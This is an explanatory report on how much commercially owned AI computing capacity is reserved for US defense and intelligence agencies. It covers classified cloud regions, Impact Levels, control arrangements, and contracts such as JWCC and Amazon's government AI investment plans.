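# Commercial AI computing capacity reserved for defense and intelligence agencies

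## Who owns, uses and controls AI computing capacity

Reserved computing capacity is hardware that a company owns but only government or government-approved users may use. Defense and intelligence agencies use it to run AI on data that they cannot put on an ordinary public cloud. Some suppliers are cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out computing power from large numbers of data centers. Others are contractors that run machines for a single agency. In both cases, the agency can use AI chips without buying them.

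Public counts of AI hardware are mostly based on ownership. A company-owned chip that only an intelligence agency may use is therefore counted as private, like chips that serve chatbots and advertising. To estimate how much of the computing power recorded as private is at a government's disposal, we need a unit for capacity and must distinguish ownership from use and control.

### Inside an AI data center

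An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI systems or run them for users. Specialized chips do most of the computing. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Engineers pack the chips close together in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall, so the chips can exchange data faster. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

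Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. The site also needs backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation to connect it to the grid.

Data center equipment is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database describes how analysts find sites in satellite photographs by their cooling units, generators and substations, then estimate a building's power from the number and size of its fans. The analysts sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because companies often keep their rental deals secret.

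### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

The simplest measure of capacity is the number of chips, but a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents, after the H100, an Nvidia GPU. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares how many 8-bit operations (calculations on very short numbers) each chip can perform per second at its peak:

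H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of one chip ÷ peak operations per second of one H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip has about 2.3 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, not memory, the network between chips or how heavily the chips are used.

A hypothetical cluster has 10,000 chips, each as fast as a TPUv7 and with a maximum draw of 1,000 watts, a round number chosen for the example. Its capacity would be 23,000 H100-equivalents. At 72 chips per rack, it would fill about 140 racks.

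Megawatts are the other common unit, partly because companies and permit offices disclose power more readily than chip counts. Here the same cluster has three different sizes:

- The chips alone draw at most 10 megawatts.
- The servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover these and the other computing equipment on the site, which brings the cluster to 17.4 megawatts of "IT power".
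- Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply come on top. Epoch AI assumes that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. That makes 21 to 24 megawatts for the whole facility.

The facility therefore needs a little more than twice the power of its chips. Published multipliers vary somewhat, and Epoch AI used 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. Mistaking a facility's power for that of its chips overstates the computing power by a factor of two or more. These figures are also maximums. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

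Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a nine- or tenfold increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, grew about seventeenfold over the same period.

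Any estimate of a government's share depends on the unit used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from early 2026, put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The imaginary cluster would be about 0.15 percent of that total. Its share of the 30 gigawatts of power is only about half as large, because its chips are newer than the average. Building and equipping the cluster would cost about $660 million, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

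### Four roles

Commercial AI developers often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

Government work can split the roles further. Suppose a cloud company owns the 10,000 chips, contractors with security clearances run them, and only one intelligence agency may use them. The cloud company is the nominal owner, the party on record as owning the hardware, whoever uses it. The contractors are the operator because they replace failed parts, install updates and watch for intruders. The agency is the user. That leaves operational control, which is the power to decide who may use a system, for what, and when to change it or switch it off.

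In the example, control is split between the agency, the contractors and the cloud company. The agency decides who logs in and which jobs run. The contractors operate the equipment, but their contract requires them to follow the agency's instructions. The cloud company cannot sell unused hours to anyone else during the agreement, but it can decline to renew, and it still owns the chips afterwards.

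The cloud security rules for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, divide the work in a similar way. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes these rules. Under its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), a program manager who rents basic computing infrastructure must secure the operating systems and applications that run on it, while the cloud company secures the servers, storage and physical networks. If the manager buys a finished application instead, the company takes over nearly all of this work, and the department remains responsible for its data and settings.

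The Defense Department can also control its data without controlling the machines that store it. DISA wants the department to hold the only keys to its encrypted data in commercial clouds. Officials can then make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without the company's help, before the storage space goes back to the company. Holding the keys would not stop the company from switching off the servers.

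Location is also a poor guide to who controls computing capacity. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) counts part of a commercial building as "on-premises", as it does a data center on a military base, if Defense Department personnel directly control that space and the department's security policies apply there.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on national security systems, the legal category for government systems that handle classified, military or intelligence work. It covers the agencies that own or operate these systems and the contractors that operate them for an agency, according to the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026). A cloud company that runs such a system for an agency can therefore have government security duties on hardware it owns.

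### Classification and the Impact Levels

The US government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. Information is Top Secret if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret if they could expect "serious damage". A lower level, Confidential, matters little for cloud computing. Everything else is unclassified, but laws and policies restrict the handling of some of it, known as controlled unclassified information.

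The Department of Defense translates these categories into four Impact Levels (IL) for cloud services. The numbers 1 and 3 are not in use.

| Impact Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information without special controls |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems |
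| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The department reviews a company's cloud service and authorizes it for a given level, and program managers choose among the authorized services. At IL2, the department relies on the internet connection and network protection that the company gives all its customers. At IL4 and above, traffic passes through the department's own access points, and the data must stay in places under US jurisdiction. The system's administrators must also be US citizens, nationals or other "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents.

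At IL6, DISA allows Secret data only in clouds that serve the Department of Defense or the federal government alone, and these clouds must either stand alone or connect only to Secret networks. Any company-owned cloud with IL6 approval is therefore reserved capacity. However, the approval covers a service rather than a number of chips, so a list of approved clouds does not show how large they are.

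DISA's scale stops at Secret, and other policies cover systems above that level. Much of the government's Top Secret computing belongs to the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The main one, Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ODNI's *ICD 503*), governs how the agencies manage risk across their shared information systems. Separate rules make sense because the systems are interconnected, so when one agency accepts a security risk, the others in effect accept it too. Many of the systems also hold Sensitive Compartmented Information, closely held intelligence that staff may handle only in specially approved rooms or buildings known as SCIFs.

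A committee on national security systems connects the two regimes at the top. The White House's June 2026 *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* re-established the committee, on which the Pentagon, the intelligence director, the budget office and the National Security Agency all have seats.

Officials also use the term "IL7", which is not one of DISA's four levels. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". An announcement that a product is available at IL7 is therefore weaker evidence of a particular approval than one about IL6.

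### Four arrangements

Agencies get access to company hardware in four main ways. They use sealed cloud regions, which are groups of data centers that a cloud company has cut off from its public cloud. They pay for computing time or the use of an AI model through service contracts. They have contractors run clusters dedicated to one agency or program. Government research laboratories also partner with companies to install and share large machines. The table shows the usual division of roles, but individual agreements depart from it.

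| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cloud region | Cloud company | Cloud company, with cleared staff | Approved agencies and their contractors |
| Contract for services | The supplier, or a cloud company it rents from | The supplier or that cloud company | Agency staff, sometimes on hardware shared with other customers |
| Dedicated cluster | Contractor or cloud company | Cleared contractor staff | One agency or program |
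| Laboratory partnership | Company, government or both | Laboratory, company or both | Laboratory researchers, sometimes also the company |

The arrangements overlap. An agency may order services under a framework contract such as the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), the Pentagon's 2022 agreement with four cloud companies, and receive them inside a sealed region.

Service contracts are the hardest to convert into a number of chips. In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. The department's official statement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, commits the companies to "provide resources" but gives no quantity of hardware. Breaking Defense noted that the department also did not disclose what it would pay, if anything.

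The same statement does give figures for GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work: more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. That much use may not require many chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word prompt. Fifty million such prompts over five months would average about 8 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the power one modern AI rack uses. Long documents and AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, take far more energy. But even at a hundred times the energy per prompt, the average would stay below one megawatt, a small part of the imaginary cluster's power.

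Renting also leaves the user dependent on the supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the eight agreements by saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". An agency with its own chips and staff to run them would have less reason to worry about a supplier's refusal, though it would still need someone to supply the AI models.

How much computing capacity a government can use therefore depends on the arrangement. An agency with exclusive use, as in the imaginary cluster, has all 23,000 H100-equivalents for the length of the contract, even when the chips sit idle. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the cloud company, so it would still count all of them as that company's. An agency that sends prompts to a shared service has the use of only the chips working on its requests at that moment, unless its contract guarantees more.

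## How classified cloud regions are built and sealed off

A classified cloud region is a copy of a company's public cloud, running Secret or Top Secret work on separate hardware that nobody can reach from the internet. Amazon set up the first one under a 2013 CIA contract reportedly worth $600 million. It "essentially replicated" its public cloud in a highly secured setting for the intelligence agencies alone, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). Microsoft, Google and Oracle now have their own classified clouds.

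### Sites and buildings

A classified region needs the same substations, generators and chillers as any other group of data centers, but the cloud company has less choice about where to build it. The site must be under US jurisdiction. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) requires a building that holds Secret data to also have government approval for classified work at the Secret level or higher.

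The company must give the agency a list of every place where it might store the data, but the public learns much less. When Amazon opened its second region for unclassified government work, Fortune (2018) gave its location only as "an unspecified area on the East Coast".

A region usually occupies several sites. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides its regions into "availability zones" in separate facilities, so that a fire or power failure at one does not stop the others. Microsoft runs its Secret cloud from three regions more than 500 miles apart, according to its *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

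DISA lets companies install equipment for the Defense Department inside an ordinary commercial data center if the equipment has its own space, which can be a room, a cage or, at a minimum, a set of locked cabinets with closed sides. The entry system must check a token or a biometric, such as a fingerprint, and record everyone who enters and leaves. Cameras and an intrusion alarm monitor the space from outside. Classified systems may need further protection. Even so, an analyst identifying data centers from satellite photographs could mistake a building that contains a classified room for an ordinary commercial site.

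### Separate hardware, networks and controls

In a public cloud, many customers share the same servers. Software divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A central control system, called the management plane, assigns each job to a server, and the cloud company's engineers use it to monitor and repair all the servers.

A classified region needs its own copy of all this, including the management plane. At IL6, DISA requires the company to keep the management plane inside the closed environment. Users connect through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret communications, or through other approved circuits. AWS also offers dedicated lines from a customer's network to its Secret regions.

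Top Secret regions are "air-gapped", meaning they have no internet connection, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. AWS advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud. Users therefore cannot log in from an ordinary office and need a secure room, such as a SCIF, with an approved connection.

Agencies inside the sealed region can share hardware much as public cloud customers do, so the Air Force can use a chip that the Army leaves idle overnight. DISA accepts software separation between Secret programs and requires physical separation only from tenants outside the federal government.

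### Why idle chips cannot serve commercial customers

A commercial customer cannot use that idle chip because the public cloud's management plane has no connection to it, so cannot assign it work, and the customer's data has no network path to it. If engineers opened such a path, the region would no longer meet the conditions of its IL6 approval. DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial product, but does not consider it "commercially available" because only a company under contract to a federal agency may provide one.

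Suppose the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, equivalent to 23,000 H100s, were in a Secret region and agencies used it half the time. On average, 11,500 H100-equivalents would be idle, and the company could not sell that capacity to anyone else. It could move the servers elsewhere permanently, but it could not sell short periods of idle time that way.

Separation is weaker in regions for unclassified government work, such as Amazon's GovCloud. According to heise online, Amazon keeps GovCloud physically and logically separate from its commercial regions, but both agencies and contractors can use it. DISA's minimum rules for unclassified data are looser still, because at IL4 a company may put government and commercial customers on the same servers if strong software controls keep them apart.

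| Level | Who may share the hardware | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL4 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments, companies that support them and, in some cases, other companies | Defense Department access points, or the internet for customers outside the department |
| IL5 | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | As at IL4 |
| IL6 | Federal agencies, and contractors running Secret systems for them | SIPRNet or other approved Secret circuits |

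An idle chip in an IL4 cloud has many more possible users than one in a Secret region. GovCloud-type capacity is a poor measure of how much defense and intelligence agencies have, because a civilian agency may be using it.

Before DISA approves an unclassified cloud service at IL4 or IL5, it considers whether the service could keep working if the Defense Department cut itself off from the internet during a conflict or a cyberattack.

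### Cleared staff and the Microsoft case

Someone with administrator access to a sealed region could still copy data or shut systems down. AWS therefore uses US citizens with security clearances to support its Top Secret cloud around the clock, and Microsoft uses them to operate its Secret cloud. At IL6, staff need citizenship, eligibility for classified access and a work reason to see the information (a "need to know"), according to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a guide by the security consultancy InfusionPoints. A company cannot pass these jobs to colleagues abroad when the US working day ends.

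Clearances can also slow a region's growth. The government investigates the staff, and a company needs a government sponsor to get its facility cleared. InfusionPoints warns that companies do not fully control how long this takes, so a company could have chips installed before it has enough cleared staff to run them.

Staffing has been a weak point in government cloud security. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers sent instructions to "digital escorts", US workers with clearances who entered the commands for them. According to ProPublica, the escorts often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful.

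The systems held sensitive unclassified data at IL4 and IL5, so the case did not show a breach of a Secret or Top Secret region. It showed how a company could follow a rule about who may access a system while people who did not qualify for access decided what was done to it. Within days Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for this work, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the department's cloud services.

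DISA tightened its staffing rules in June 2026. It now treats all company personnel with access to a system as administrators and requires a Tier 3 background investigation for them at IL4, IL5 and IL6. Escorts remain acceptable for cleaners, delivery workers and others who enter the building but have no electronic access. According to InfusionPoints' reading of the rules, escorts cannot replace the required checks for anyone who can connect remotely, run commands or provide technical support. The change will take time because companies can keep working through staffing gaps under an approved plan while investigations are pending.

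### Accreditation

Before an agency can put Secret data in a cloud, two sets of officials must accept the risk. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first assesses the provider's service and grants it a provisional authorization. An official responsible for the agency's system then decides whether to run it on that service and, if they approve, grants the system an authority to operate. DISA can withdraw its authorization if the provider stops meeting the requirements, though it regards this as an extreme measure.

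Approval of a classified region covers only some of the company's services. Amazon's Secret region received IL6 authorization when it opened in November 2017, and DISA later added 11 more AWS services to that authorization. An AI tool on the public cloud may be missing from the classified one until officials have reviewed it, and buying more chips for the region does not shorten that wait.

Top Secret clouds follow the intelligence agencies' own risk rules, ICD 503. Nuclear weapons information has separate rules. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud environment with AWS for "Secret/Restricted Data", the legal category for Secret nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). Amazon describes it as the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorization for such data, so earlier approvals for Secret military work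 evidently did not cover it.

### Getting software and AI models inside

On the public cloud, engineers can send a software fix to every server over the network. An air gap blocks network access for engineers as well as intruders, so someone has to move each file across a guarded boundary.

Sonatype, which sells software for isolated networks, describes how files enter them in a sponsored article, *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*. Some files go through a cross-domain system, a gateway that inspects what passes between networks of different classification. Others go through a diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Where the rules still allow it, staff can also carry files in on approved drives. Before a file enters, the intake process scans it for malware and checks its type and origin. Sometimes two people must take part.

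AI models cross the boundary in the same way. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable chips and software can run the model from a copy of them. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Users in a sealed region cannot send their questions to a model on the public internet, so they need a copy inside. That copy stays the same until someone brings in a newer one.

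The usual checks on a model confirm where the file came from and that it carries no known malware. Sonatype argues that they miss much of what matters, including what data the developer trained the model on and what other software it depends on. According to Sonatype, almost no classified environment keeps a lasting record of which weights entered which network. The company sells a product in this area, but its description of the checks also explains why staff can't predict much about a model's behavior from a clean malware scan.

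How long a software update takes to reach a classified region depends on how often transfers are scheduled. In Sonatype's examples, a program with weekly transfers can install a fix within days, while one that treats each transfer as an exceptional event may wait three months. New commercial software can take much longer because it needs accreditation first. AWS promotes a program that helps software companies get their products into its classified regions in "months rather than years". A Top Secret region may therefore run older AI models than a public region with the same chips.

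### What the four companies offer

Amazon has been in this business longest. Over 14 years, it opened two government regions at each level, one in the east and one in the west. Most of the dates come from Amazon. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported the opening of Top Secret-West, and AWS (2025) announced the opening of Secret-West.

| Amazon region | Opened | Highest level of data |
|---|---|---|
| GovCloud (US-West) | 2011 | Controlled unclassified |
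| Top Secret-East | 2014 | Top Secret |
| Secret-East | 2017 | Secret |
| GovCloud (US-East) | 2018 | Controlled unclassified |
| Top Secret-West | 2021 | Top Secret |
| Secret-West | 2025 | Secret |

Users of the Top Secret cloud can run AI models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. AWS also advertises generative AI, machine learning and high-performance computing in its Secret cloud.

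Microsoft's classified clouds are Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret, which opened to customers in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies.

Google's main classified product is an air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Customers can host it in their own buildings, so some of Google's classified capacity may be on government property. Google announced authorization for Secret and Top Secret work in 2024, and later made its Gemini models available on the air-gapped system. Oracle sells defense and intelligence customers "isolated regions", which also have no internet connection.

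All four companies are on the Pentagon's JWCC contract. None publishes the number of AI chips in its classified regions, so comparing their products and opening dates cannot show which has the most computing power.

### Contractors inside Amazon's Secret cloud

Defense contractors also handle Secret data, and most have had to build and maintain their own computer rooms for it. On June 30, 2026, Amazon opened AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets contractors and approved research institutions run their own classified work in its Secret-East region. Northrop Grumman, a large weapons and aerospace company, was the first customer.

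To join, a contractor needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies that handle classified information. AWS then sets up a private line from the contractor's existing secure building. Amazon says setting up a new classified environment this way takes days, compared with months for a contractor that has to buy and install hardware. It is offering up to $20 million in credits over three years to help customers move.

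DISA's January 2025 rules let contractors use an IL6 cloud for Secret systems they operated for the Defense Department and, with approval, for their own storage of some Secret defense information. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) nevertheless describes a cloud for contractor-owned classified work as a first for the defense industry.

How much hardware the contractors share with agencies is unclear. MeriTalk quoted Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, as saying that contractors get "their own tenancy within the AWS Secret region". A tenancy is normally a separate account on shared servers, but Amazon's summary of the launch describes a "physically and logically isolated environment" for contractors. If that means separate servers, Northrop Grumman cannot use a chip that the Army leaves idle. If the servers are shared,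 contractors and agencies may compete for capacity at busy times. Either way, some of the capacity in Amazon's Secret cloud now serves private companies instead of agencies.

### Amazon's $50 billion plan

On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with hardware including Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Agencies could use it to train and run models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

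Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts would equal 13 to 26 typical large data centers, which Heise online puts at 50 to 100 megawatts each. The plan's cost is plausible for that size, since 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $49 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Amazon has not specified whether the 1.3 gigawatts refers to IT power or to the whole facility. If it covers the whole facility, there would be fewer chips.

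Amazon did not say how it would divide the capacity among the three kinds of region, and any estimate of military and intelligence computing depends heavily on that split. If most of the capacity goes to GovCloud, civilian agencies could be the main users. Amazon's examples of uses include drug discovery and energy research as well as satellite image analysis. If most of it goes to the Secret and Top Secret regions, the plan would be a very large addition to sealed capacity. Amazon also did not name any agency that had agreed to buy a share.

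The company planned to break ground in 2026 but, as MeriTalk noted at the time, gave no locations or detailed construction schedule. At the end of June 2026, Levy still described 1.3 gigawatts as "the goal". No groundbreaking appears to have been publicly announced by early December, and Amazon has not reported any completed capacity under the plan. "Up to $50 billion" is therefore a limit on planned spending, and it would be wrong to count the 1.3 gigawatts as computing power the government can use today.

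### The 100,000 Nvidia GPUs

Amazon's second announcement, made with Nvidia on August 26, 2026, was a plan to build "AI factories", the companies' term for large AI data centers, for the US government. These would include 100,000 GPUs for federal and national security work at IL6 and above, so all of these GPUs would be in sealed regions rather than GovCloud.

The same announcement included 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs for Amazon's worldwide fleet in 2027 and 2028. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, treats the government chips as part of this expansion. Amazon says the 2 million will go "across its global infrastructure, including AI factories", which partly supports that reading, but the phrase may refer to AWS AI Factories, a product that gives customers around the world dedicated infrastructure. Amazon lists the government project separately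 and gives no date for it.

The 100,000 GPUs are probably part of the 2 million, which would make them 5 percent of it, but neither company has confirmed this. Until one does, it is safer to count 2 million in total, because adding the two numbers could count the same chips twice.

The overlap with the $50 billion plan is just as uncertain. At 72 GPUs and a little over 100 kilowatts per rack, 100,000 GPUs would need at least 140 megawatts of IT power, and newer racks may draw much more. The GPUs would fit easily within the earlier plan's 1.3 gigawatts, and could be either the first large purchase under it or an addition to it. As with that plan, the companies did not name the agencies or the sites. They also did not say how the chips would be divided between Secret and Top Secret work.

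Amazon still has to persuade agencies to move more of their existing systems to its cloud. In June 2026 it offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in migration credits through October 2030, and acknowledged that many "have yet to migrate". Amazon cannot rent spare chips in its classified regions to commercial customers, so it has a good reason to install chips there in stages as government demand grows.

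## What the Pentagon and intelligence cloud contracts buy

Agencies mostly buy computing in classified regions through framework contracts, which set the suppliers, rules and maximum prices in advance but not how much agencies will buy. The best documented is JWCC, the Pentagon's contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It has a $9 billion ceiling for all four companies combined, but the orders on record add up to much less.

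### From ceiling to invoice

Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022) is the public, partly redacted copy of Amazon's JWCC contract. It guarantees Amazon at least one order, worth $100,000 or more, over the life of the contract. The other three companies have the same guarantee, so the department promised the four a combined minimum of $400,000, about 0.004 percent of the ceiling. Any further spending depends on task orders, the specific purchases that defense offices make under the contracts.

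If an Army program wants to analyze satellite images, a contracting officer normally has to give all four companies a "fair opportunity" to compete for the work. The winner receives a task order with a time limit and spending caps. The process takes 45 business days on average, according to *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026), a report by the military communications association AFCEA on a conference where DISA officials spoke.

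The program's staff then choose services from the company's online catalog, at prices no higher than commercial customers pay. Each month the company bills for the amount of each service used. It must warn the contracting officer when use reaches 75 percent of a cap, and it must stop work before use exceeds the cap. When the order ends, the contracting office releases any money left over.

If the program runs 100 AI chips for 200 hours each in a month, at a hypothetical price of $5 per chip-hour, the bill is $100,000. Running 27 chips day and night that month would cost nearly the same. So even a spending record that listed AI chips separately would show only how many chip-hours the program bought, not how many chips it could use at once.

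### Paying for use, committing and reserving

An agency can make three kinds of commitment to a cloud company. The weakest is metered use, in which the agency pays only for what it uses. It can also commit to spending a minimum amount, usually in return for a discount, or reserve particular hardware and pay for it even when the chips are idle, like the agency with exclusive use of the hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster.

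| Type of purchase | What the agency pays for | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metered use | The services it consumes | The normal method under JWCC |
| Minimum commitment | An agreed amount, whether or not it uses the services | $100,000 per company over the life of JWCC |
| Reserved hardware | Particular machines for a set period | No JWCC quantity found; Amazon is promoting reservations to agencies |

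Cloud companies often sell "reserved instances", which give customers a lower price for committing to a certain amount of computing for a year or more. JWCC suppliers are not allowed to list these in their catalogs, and the department does not accept commitments that could outlast a task order. The contract allows for reservations in individual orders once officials have worked out how to make them comply with fiscal and contract law. Some orders may therefore include reservations that the public cannot see.

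Amazon is now promoting reservations for its government supercomputing. AWS invited agencies, national laboratories and contractors to a conference session in November 2026 on how to "reserve pod capacity" in its AI supercomputing pods. The invitation suggests that Amazon will sell named blocks of hardware to government users, but it doesn't show that any agency has bought one.

JWCC also reserves hardware more loosely, by restricting who may use it. Its user base includes the entire Defense Department, and Amazon needs approval from the responsible security authority before it lets anyone outside that base onto classified JWCC infrastructure. Amazon also needs approval to reuse the hardware at a different classification level or to hand parts of it to an organization outside the department, so it can't decide on its own to remove even idle servers from a classified region.

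A chip in a classified region can be reserved for the Defense Department as a whole even though no office has paid to hold it. Amazon decides how many such chips to install and bears most of the cost if nobody uses them. The metered bills contain little information about this idle capacity.

### What control the contract leaves with Amazon

The contractor owns and runs the infrastructure. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* makes the contractor responsible for the equipment, facilities and staff, except what the government agrees to provide. Government officials may not supervise those staff, but they can ask for someone's removal and test the systems with simulated cyberattacks.

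Amazon must also keep legal title to the infrastructure, or another "claim of right" over it, so that it can make rapid changes when someone finds a security weakness. A dataset that lists this hardware as Amazon's therefore reflects a contract requirement.

The department can end its use of metered services immediately at no extra cost, but Amazon cannot end the agreement on its own, even if it believes the government has broken the terms. The contract overrides any commercial license that would let Amazon disable a service at once, and gives the government 90 days to correct the problem. While a dispute is pending, Amazon must keep working and follow the contracting officer's decisions.

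Under these terms, Amazon would breach its contract if it switched off its servers to put pressure on the department, though it would still be physically able to do so. The agency therefore has more operational control than a simple rental would suggest, at least until the order ends.

### From one supplier to several

The CIA's 2013 contract relied on Amazon alone. The Pentagon also planned to use a single company for its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion. Eversden (2019) reported in *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon* that the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, warned in June 2019 that further delays would harm troops. Microsoft won the contract that October, but Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021.

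By then the CIA had moved to several suppliers. In November 2020 it chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), under which they compete for orders from the intelligence agencies. The contract is reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, chose Amazon alone in 2021 for a contract reportedly worth up to $10 billion. Microsoft protested, and the NSA chose Amazon again in 2022 after a new evaluation.

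The Pentagon announced its plan for JWCC the same month it cancelled JEDI. The award came 17 months later, according to *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022). It let the department buy from four cloud companies without a reseller, at the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret levels. Competition gave the department more choice but left each company less certain of its future sales than a sole supplier would have been.

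The intelligence contracts are much harder to study because the agencies do not publish their C2E orders. Without those orders, the reported value is not a reliable guide to how much computing they have bought.

### JWCC orders so far

JWCC started slowly. In June 2024, about 18 months after the award, the department's chief information officer put orders at nearly $700 million. That August, DISA's director put them at $996 million and said another 20 orders were on the way, according to AFCEA's *The Military’s Cloud Sees Almost $1 Billion in Task Orders*.

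Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk reported the latest usable total from a DISA industry conference: more than $3.9 billion in orders "as of the last fiscal year". The conference appears to have been held in late 2025. If so, the total covers orders through that September. Orders had grown about fourfold in 13 months and reached 43 percent of the ceiling. Byron Stephenson, a senior DISA cloud official, attributed some of the growth to large Army orders and increasing Air Force use.

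AFCEA quotes DISA's JWCC program manager, Alee Long, as saying in 2026 that more than 200 task orders had a "life-cycle value" of just over $7 million. That must be a mistake, since orders had approached $1 billion two years earlier. Long may have said $7 billion, but the figure is unusable without a correction.

Public spending data give a much lower number. GovTribe, a company that compiles federal contract records, counted about $1 billion in JWCC obligations by September 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay. Amazon's share was $564 million (55 percent) and Microsoft's was $291 million (28 percent). Google and Oracle shared the rest.

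Most of the gap probably exists because the figures count different things. A task order can include optional future years, and officials may count its full value at the start. If a five-year order is worth up to $100 million, the department might obligate only $20 million for the first year. Some orders may also be missing from public records because they are secret. Payments can be lower than either figure, because offices release the money they do not use.

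In December 2025 the Navy gave task orders to Google and Oracle, adding to its existing use of Amazon and Microsoft. Its announcement, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025), promised access to AI services, including generative AI. It did not give the orders' value or any quantity of hardware, so it reveals little about computing capacity.

Six months later the Navy gave each of the four companies a single order covering all of the Navy's use of that company's cloud. The Navy wanted to speed up purchases and get larger volume discounts, according to *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* (Smith, 2026). If the discounts work as planned, the Navy could use more computing for the same money.

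### How much of the money buys AI computing

None of the reported $3.9 billion can be identified as AI computing, because the contract has no separate line for AI. It divides purchases by classification level and separates cloud services from support such as training and advice. An office that stores maintenance records and one that runs a language model could both charge their bills to "Secret Classified Cloud".

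According to Long, most of the JWCC workload is at Impact Levels 5 and 6. That makes JWCC more relevant to defense computing than a general government cloud contract would be, but an Impact Level 6 workload may need no AI chips. The published totals don't show what share of the spending goes to AI.

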